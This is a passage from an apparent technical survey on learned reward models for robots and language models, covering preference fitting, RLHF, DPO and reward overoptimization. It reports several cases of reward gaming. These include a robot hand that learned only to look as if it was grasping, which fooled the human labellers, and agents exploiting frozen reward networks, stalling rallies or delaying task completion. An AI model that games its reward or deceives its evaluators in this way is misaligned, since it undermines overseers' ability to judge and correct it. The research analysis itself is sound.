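Along a trajectory, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total reward depends only on the first and last images. The representation determines how close an image is to the goal, so a lamp switched on in the background might increase the distance as much as a misplaced cup. VIP and LIV, which the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) cites, are representations designed to provide rewards.

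*RoboScape-R* (2025) compared several rewards in a scene that was not in the training data. A reward based on embeddings did worse than one from a world model, a network trained on large amounts of data to predict how a scene will change. Only the policy trained with the world model completed the task. The comparison of reward curves used one successful trajectory, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

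### Success classifiers

A success classifier needs only images of outcomes. The network learns to distinguish images in which the task is finished from images in which it isn't, and the policy is rewarded for reaching images that the classifier rates as finished. The policy may find images that the classifier wrongly rates as finished, such as one in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the object. Adding the policy's own images to the unfinished set corrects such errors, but it also turns the classifier into a GAIL discriminator with goal images as the expert data, so its output approaches 0.5 as the policy improves.

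False positives do the most damage when success is rare. If a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the classifier accepts every success but also 5% of failures, only 51% of the accepted attempts are successes. Almost half of the rewards therefore reinforce failure.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested learned rewards on three simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned the same vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to judge videos of whole attempts in three ways: success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a progress score from 1 to 5. Policies trained on either progress score improved almost as fast as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on the learned success signal did significantly worse. Since the true signal was also success or failure, the classifier's errors caused the worse performance,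 rather than the form of the reward.

A classifier can still be useful alongside another reward. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate both progress and success, treating the last frame of each demonstration as a success and earlier frames as unfinished. They used the success estimate to end each attempt while a real robot practised. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. When a RoboReward model supplied both the reward and the success signal, the robot reached only 55%, because that model often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object and ended the attempt.

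### Progress through a video

Progress rewards get their labels from time. If a demonstration has $T$ frames, frame $t$ is labelled

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T},$$

and a network learns to predict this number from the images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink". Nobody has to score the frames by hand. *Large Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to videos from 24 data sources, taking 11 evenly spaced frames from each, labelled 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.

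The labels assume that the demonstrator makes steady progress. If someone pauses for a fifth of a video, the identical frames during the pause have labels that differ by up to 0.2, and the network can at best predict their average. Failed attempts cause more trouble because elapsed time gives the wrong label when, for example, a robot drops a mug halfway to the sink and makes no further progress.

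If a policy receives the progress estimate as a reward at every step and the episode ends on success, it can gain more by delaying completion. Staying at 0.9 for 20 steps gives a total reward of 18, while finishing immediately gives 1. Rewarding only the increase in progress removes this incentive because the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Lee and colleagues' models avoid the problem by giving a single score at the end of an attempt.

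Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on comparisons between videos so that it could learn from failed attempts without labels for how much progress those attempts made. They started from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with human videos. Robometer predicts both progress and which of two videos better follows an instruction. Some pairs contain a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. In others, one video shows a different task, or the researchers play part of a successful video backwards to imitate lost progress.

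They measured the effect of each part on robots and scenes that were not in the training data:

| Training signal | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between the final rewards and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Without ties, 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation between reward and time barely changes, although some papers use it as their main test. A reward that ignored the images and only tracked elapsed time would score 1 on that test, yet it would give the same final reward to an attempt that dropped the mug and one that delivered it.

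### Vision-language models as judges

The simplest way to use a vision-language model is to show it a video and ask how well the robot did. Such models were trained on many more objects and scenes than any set of robot demonstrations contains. GVL, for example, shuffles the frames of a video so that the model cannot infer progress from their order, then prompts it to estimate the progress in each frame. TOPReward prompts the model to judge whether the robot has completed the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

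Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 real robot videos with human-checked scores from 1 to 5 and tested 22 models. GPT-5 mini was wrong by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, by 0.91. The two worst models had errors of about 1.5 and 1.6, while always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The comparison covers models available by January 2026.

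They then fine-tuned two open models on about 45,000 scored videos, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. The main obstacle was that robot data sets contain mostly successes, so they created failures by changing the instructions paired with the videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts. The larger fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, had an error of 0.67, the lowest of all 22 models. Training the smaller model without either kind of artificial failure raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45.

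The researchers also used these judgements to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The gap between RoboReward and the human judge is five attempts on the first task and two on the second, so its size is uncertain, but the ranking agrees with the benchmark. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on new videos correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained with that model.

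### Testing on new tasks, scenes and robots

A general-purpose reward model is useful only if it works on tasks it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues tested on unseen tasks in the sense that no task description appeared in both the training and test data, but many test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, with the same robots and rooms. Accuracy still varied widely. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one collection and 1.37 on another, and the best RoboReward model was off by 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

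Liang and colleagues ran a harder test on 976 new trajectories, which they recorded at three institutions from varied camera angles. The trajectories covered six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from Robometer's training data. In ranking attempts by quality, Robometer scored 0.64, the two RoboReward models 0.50 and 0.47, and GVL with GPT-5 mini 0.19. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both its training method and its larger data set contributed to its lead.

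RoboDopamine, another fine-tuned model, scored 0.45, but its developers designed it to receive a picture of the goal, which this test did not provide. The larger RoboReward did slightly better on Lee and colleagues' benchmark but slightly worse here. Small differences between reward models therefore depend on the test, and in both papers the developers of the winning model also designed the test.

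Pretraining on images and text seems essential for this kind of generalisation. Liang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a 500-million-parameter network that had no such pretraining, and trained it on the same million trajectories. Its ranking score was 0.01, barely better than chance.

### Which methods still use the likelihood

Most of these rewards no longer maximise the probability of the demonstrator's behaviour. The table lists what each one fits.

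| Reward | Target of the fit |
|---|---|
| AIRL on images | Likelihood of the demonstrations, if the policy keeps up with the reward |
| IQ-Learn on Atari | The same likelihood, with a penalty on large rewards |
| Cost on frozen features (almonds) | Likelihood, with a normaliser estimated from samples |
| GAIL, VAIL and TRAIL | Whether an image comes from the expert or the policy |
| Distance to a goal image | None, once the representation is frozen |
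| Success classifier | Whether an image shows a finished task |
| Progress reward | The position of a frame in its video |
| Robometer | Position, success and comparisons between videos |
| RoboReward | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Prompted vision-language model | None |

Training a progress model maximises the likelihood of the time labels given the images. This likelihood has no normaliser that sums over what the demonstrator could have done instead, so the model cannot learn from the options the demonstrator did not choose.

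Suppose we filmed the commuter's ten trips to work and trained a progress model on the videos. Progress rises from 0 at home to 1 at the office on all three routes, so the model gives every route the same final reward. The commuter took route A six times, B three times and C once. The maximum-likelihood fit infers the toll and ferry weights from these proportions, but for the progress model they change only how many training videos there are of each route. Its reward can therefore indicate that the commuter has arrived, but not how much the commuter dislikes tolls or ferries.

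Comparing successful with failed attempts doesn't provide this information either, because all ten trips succeed. A robot trained on such a reward could put the mug in the sink by a route every demonstrator avoided, for instance by sweeping the other dishes aside, and still receive the full reward unless its training data included that kind of failure.

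## Networks fitted to comparisons

An interviewer can find out directly how much the commuter dislikes tolls and ferries by showing the commuter recordings of two trips, asking which trip they would rather have made, and repeating this with other pairs. The commuter doesn't need to drive well, and the recordings can come from any car, including a robot car that is still learning.

### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

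Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such answers in 1952. Applied to trajectories, it makes the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ depend on their total rewards:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. It gives 0.5 for a difference of 0, 0.73 for a difference of 1 and 0.95 for a difference of 3. The formula is the earlier softmax over whole trajectories, limited to two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fit as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary choice model.

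With the toll and ferry weights from the ten trips, −1.10 and −1.79, the commuter should prefer A to B in 67% of comparisons, A to C in 86% and B to C in 75%. If the commuter's answers match these proportions, maximum likelihood gives the same weights.

Writing $\tau^+$ for the preferred trajectory in each pair and $\tau^-$ for the other, the log-likelihood of $M$ answers and the gradient for a single answer are

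$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P(\tau_m^+ \succ \tau_m^-), \qquad \nabla \log P = (1 - P)\,\big(\nabla R(\tau^+) - \nabla R(\tau^-)\big).$$

An answer changes the weights more when the model assigned it a lower probability $P$. When both weights are zero, preferring A to B gives a gradient of (0.5, −0.5), which raises the toll weight and lowers the ferry weight.

This gradient requires only the two recordings. The demonstration likelihood also needs the expected feature counts, so every change to the reward requires another round of soft value iteration or an updated sampler. The comparison likelihood's normaliser has two terms, both known, so no planning is needed until the reward has been fitted. The list of alternatives also matters less. Adding the back road D to the demonstration likelihood's normaliser changed the commuter's toll weight from −1.10 to +0.85, but D affects a fit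 to comparisons only if someone compares it with another route.

Adding the same constant to every total reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on differences in reward. Comparisons among A, B and C therefore can't determine the weight on the parking charge, just as the trips couldn't. But the interviewer chooses the questions and can ask about the train, which has no parking charge. The commuter should prefer the train to route A 98% of the time if the parking weight is −3, and 13% of the time if it is 3.

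A constant added to the reward of every step cancels only when both clips have the same number of steps. Potential shaping usually doesn't cancel, because two short clips rarely start and end in the same states. Comparisons of clips can therefore separate rewards that demonstrations cannot. For example, the three tied rewards in the earlier table give different predictions of how often the commuter prefers a clip of the harbour road to a clip of route A, just as they did for the new bridge. This works only if the commuter judges the clip without considering the ferry that comes after it.

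### From pixels to reward with a few thousand labels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this likelihood to train neural network rewards for simulated robots and Atari games. While a policy trains on the current reward, people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward network trains on all the comparisons so far. People can also answer that the clips are equally good, which counts as half a vote for each, or that they can't tell, which removes the pair. Their instructions were to judge only what happens in the clip.

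For Atari, the network received the same 28,224 pixel values that the early adversarial methods had failed on. It is trained by ordinary supervised learning on images, and the labels stay valid as the policy improves, whereas GAIL's discriminator output drifts towards 0.5. Both clips in a pair come from the same agent, so the network can't score well by detecting who made the recording. Discriminators had done this by memorising the expert's starting arrangements.

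The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they changed the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$, which never falls below 0.05. Under the plain formula, choosing the wrong option by mistake in a pair whose rewards differ by 10 lowers the log-likelihood by 10. With the change, a mistake lowers it by at most 3 and so can't distort the reward as much.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
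|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, equal to the true reward on some |
| Robot backflip | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of labelling |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, confused when the scenery changed |

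The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and the researchers labelled the comparisons for those themselves. For most of the other tasks they hired contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison. A day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

The robot tasks are a less demanding test than they look, because the true rewards were at most quadratic in the robot's positions and speeds. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough. Each curve for human labels also comes from a single run. The Atari results were more mixed. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents never matched those trained on the true score, even with error-free artificial labels. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to pass the first level, possibly because short clips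 of that game are confusing.

On Enduro, human labels worked better than the true score with the same learning algorithm. The score rises only when the player passes a car, which random play rarely achieves, but people also preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing one. The learned reward so reflected people's idea of how to make progress as well as the goal of the game.

On the robot tasks, fitting the network to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals vary widely in size. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

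### Demonstrations and comparisons together

A person can compare only what the agent has done. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before anything good happens, so a beginner's clips all look equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore started with recordings by an expert game tester. They trained the policy to imitate the expert, then improved it with a reward network fitted to comparisons. In some runs they also generated labels automatically, by assuming that an expert's clip is better than one from the newly trained policy.

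They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. In most runs a program supplied the labels by preferring the clip with the higher game score. The combined method beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye, and the agents played Pong and Enduro better than people. Comparisons alone led to no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

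People were better labellers than the program on only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse on three. On Montezuma's Revenge, labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that encouraging this created places where the agent got stuck repeating useless movements. The labellers also penalised dying, which the game's score does not. Part of the disagreement between the learned reward and the score therefore came from different goals, not from error.

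### Learning more than the demonstrator could do

Comparisons can also make use of bad demonstrations. For example, a driver might record route A with a toll, route B with a ferry, and route C with both, then rank them in that order from best to worst. Ranking B above C implies that the toll is bad, and ranking A above C implies that the ferry is bad. The fitted reward therefore rates the back road D, which has neither, above every recorded route. Maximizing a demonstration likelihood would instead fit a reward that makes the recorded routes likely choices.

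Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, based a method called T-REX on this idea. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by true score. Ranking 12 playthroughs gives only 66 pairs, so for most games they cut the playthroughs into 6,000 pairs of short clips and labelled each pair by the ranking of the full playthroughs. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor playthrough can contain a good clip. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on the reward learned from these pairs, with no further labels.

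| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration on seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high on four of them. The scores come from the best of three runs. Poor demonstrations worsened GAIL's results, so it received ten recordings of the best demonstrator instead of the mixed set, but it still failed on most games.

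Brown and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward could predict the true scores of games played much better than those it was trained on, and for five games it did. On Pong, the reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, so the agent still lost on average, but by less. On Q*bert, the predictions were poor. The agent got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained, so the score is weak evidence that the reward captured the demonstrator's aim.

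The method also assumes that a game progresses over time. When cutting clips, the researchers always started the clip from the better recording at the same point as the clip from the worse one, or later. This encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on, like the progress rewards for robots. In Enduro, short clips were too brief for the player to score any points, so the researchers compared whole games with some frames left out.

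T-REX can work with imperfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari recordings, between 63% and 88% of their pairwise rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games. On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried replacing the rankings with the assumption that an agent's later attempts are better than its earlier ones, and the results were mostly similar to those with true rankings.

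### Reward models for text

For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the starting state and the response is the trajectory. People or another model read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward network is usually a language model too, with an output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. If $y^+$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, the training loss is

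$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-))}}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood as logistic regression on reward differences. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, and the book warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure.

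Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train a policy. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the policy close to a reference model. The reference model is usually trained on written demonstrations, which can also serve as evidence about a reward, as the next section explains.

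Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward network. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a likelihood that depends only on the policy, so training can adjust the policy directly. A single network then represents both policy and reward, as in IQ-Learn.

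Both approaches usually pool the answers of many people, so the fitted reward may describe none of them, just as the single fit to two commuters' trips described neither commuter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the pooled result depends on whom the researchers ask and how they sample the comparisons, so it is not a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem.

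A comparison label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models therefore learn surface correlations. If the better answers in the data tend to be longer, the model may reward length.

A newer type of reward model generates its verdict as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trains judges that read two stories and answer "A" or "B". Judges that answer immediately learn by maximum likelihood on the correct answers, while those that write out their reasoning first learn by reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. During policy training, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts cancel out. Because the judge doesn't score each story separately, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

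### Optimising a fixed reward too hard

A learned reward can fit every comparison and still be wrong about trajectories nobody has compared. The reward learned from comparisons among A, B and C gives the back road D a total of 0, more than any of the three. A robot car trained on this reward would always take D, which the commuter never uses. Optimisation searches for the highest learned reward, so it tends to find errors of this kind.

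*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual definition of overoptimization, in which training on a fixed learned reward almost always raises that reward, but the true reward rises only at first and then often falls. The paper's remedy, combining several reward models, only partly solves the problem. A later section discusses what such ensembles reveal.

Early game experiments showed that a reward network can mislead agents when it is no longer updated with new labels. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward networks from their successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those that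 had trained alongside the reward, and their learned reward climbed while their game score collapsed. The frozen networks did not give significantly better results than training agent and reward together on any of the nine games, even though a finished reward network should make the task easier to learn.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and fitted smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

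They used two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight in DPO. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, where the policy has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is good evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it.

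Larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy more. The KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it acted like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

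Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. First, a proxy contains noise, and choosing the response with the highest score partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller than expected but never turns it into a loss, so the decline must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range that the labels cover and worse beyond it.

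The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely go with a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$, and that learns from $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

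$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest. The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller limit wastes labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

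Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the limit set by the data slowly. With $p = 1$, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained almost as much, 99.0%, but the square-root curve fitted better for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes pairs chosen in advance without knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover labels collected in response to the policy's behaviour.

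### Fresh labels during training

Such labels are the standard remedy for over-optimisation. Once the robot car starts using the back road, the interviewer can ask the commuter about it using recordings of those trips. If the commuter prefers A to D in nine comparisons out of ten, and the reward has a feature for the back road, the fit gives that feature a weight of −3.30 and the policy returns to A.

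Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting labels while they trained their main agents. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when it was frozen. When labels kept arriving, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, particularly if the labels contained errors, and then recovered. However, most of these experiments used a program that labelled clips by their true score, so they show the effect of fresh labels when the labeller rarely makes mistakes.

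Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much language models would benefit from training in several rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $k$ rounds cover the same total distance $d$ as a single round, the predicted gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the score. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

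*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation, with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the decrease began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how much the policy could improve.

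Fresh responses don't help in the same way if the judge stays fixed. Raychev and colleagues generated new stories from the current policy throughout training but never updated the judge. They rated the policy with a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. If these ratings use the standard chess scale, the gold model would pick a story from the policy at its peak over one from the end of training about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended higher, at 542.

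The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size, but the direct judges, which answer without reasoning first, trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter direct judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and that a smaller check with another gold model was inconclusive. Even so, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons poorly predicted how well it would work during training.

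New labels from people can correct only the faults that people notice. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Labellers who can't see the difference will keep preferring clips of the false grasp, however many they compare.

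## Rewards inferred from demonstration text

Developers usually train a language model on written demonstrations (example answers to prompts) before training it on comparisons. Like the taxi drivers' trips, these answers record people's choices, so we can look for a reward that explains them.

To infer rewards from demonstration text, we treat writing as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding the token to the text gives the next state, and the episode ends when the model outputs a special end token. The transitions are deterministic and known, so we don't have to learn the dynamics, which were the main obstacle for robot arms.

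### Fine-tuning as policy likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning makes the tokens of the example answers as probable as possible. If answer $i$ consists of tokens $a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}, \dots$, it maximises

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

This is behaviour cloning. It fits a policy directly and contains no reward.

Suppose the commuter answers the question "How did you get to work?" ten times, writing "Tollway" six times, "Ferry" three times and "Ferry, tollway" once. A model fine-tuned on these answers starts with "Tollway" 60% of the time and "Ferry" 40% of the time. After "Ferry", it stops 75% of the time and adds "tollway" 25% of the time. The log-likelihood of the ten answers is −8.98, the same as for the toll and ferry weights fitted to the commuter's ten trips.

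Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, prove a general version of this match between inverse reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the writer is assumed to have chosen tokens by a softmax over Q-values, and the logits are treated as those Q-values, the likelihood in inverse reinforcement learning equals the fine-tuning likelihood up to a constant. Any set of Q-values corresponds to some reward, so searching over all rewards leads to the same policy as searching over all policies.

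The two methods give different results when something restricts the reward. If "Back road" is also a possible answer, but the reward has only a toll weight and a ferry weight, the best fit gives "Back road" a probability of 18%, as it did for the trips, while fine-tuning can lower that probability to almost zero. Penalizing the size of the reward also makes the results differ, as does training on text that the model generates itself.

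Fine-tuning also has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. When the model continues its own text, an early mistake can lead to passages unlike anything in the examples.

### Token scores as rewards

If the logits are Q-values, we can calculate a reward from them with the formula that IQ-Learn uses. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call the result the endogenous reward:

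$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

Here $V$ is the soft value, and the temperature $\alpha$ is usually 1. The formula needs no further training and gives a reward for every token. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) credits Rafailov and colleagues with the underlying result that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

The rewards of single tokens are partly arbitrary because adding a constant to every logit in one state does not change any probabilities, as Hao and colleagues point out. This shifts reward between tokens in the same way as potential shaping, and fine-tuning does not favor one version over another.

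The shifts cancel when we add up the rewards of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the reward ranks answers by how likely the model was to write them. "Tollway" gets the highest reward because the commuter wrote it most often. If most people online gave the same wrong answer, that answer would get the highest reward too. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the argument assumes near-optimal demonstrations, which is more plausible for carefully written examples than for ordinary web pages. *LC-ERD* (2026) describes the reward in the logits as capturing the logical consistency of the training data, but the same derivation would work for a model trained on logically inconsistent text.

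Training on this reward changes how often the model gives each answer without adding information about which answers are good. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy is the original model. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the most probable answer. If a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the original model replaces the bonus and $\alpha = 1$, the commuter's answers change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%.

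Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 60,000 pairs of dialogue lines, calculated a token reward from its logits, and trained a new policy on a million film subtitles without replies. The BLEU score, which here measures how many sequences of up to two words an output shares with a reference text, rose from 8.96 to 11.02. It reached only 9.10 when the model trained on its own replies as if they were correct. Their formula uses the highest logit in place of the soft value, so the optimal policy always picks the token with the highest logit. The original model could already do that, so the gain must come from the training process or the extra prompts, not from information that the model lacked.

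Li and colleagues claim a larger theoretical benefit from reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. They state that it makes the bound on the model's error grow in proportion to the answer's length rather than to the square of the length, though a better bound doesn't guarantee a better model. They also report that the reward outperformed prompted language-model judges and could outperform reward models trained on human comparisons.

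Another of their bounds, $\alpha H \epsilon / 2$, limits how far the reward's predicted preferences can be from the true ones. Here $H$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$, 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is no constraint because the distance can never exceed 1.

Some reward models ask a language model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case of their formula in which the verdict is the text being scored. This reward can be more informative than one based on the probability of the answer itself, because a model can often write a wrong answer and still give "Yes" a low probability afterwards.

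### Penalising large rewards

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite IQ-Learn as fine-tuning with one extra term. Their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The squared term contains the reward implied by the logits, up to scale. With $\lambda = 0$, training is ordinary fine-tuning. A larger $\lambda$ penalises large rewards, much as a Gaussian prior would, and makes training favour some values of $V$ over others. The penalty also links each token to the value of the text that follows it.

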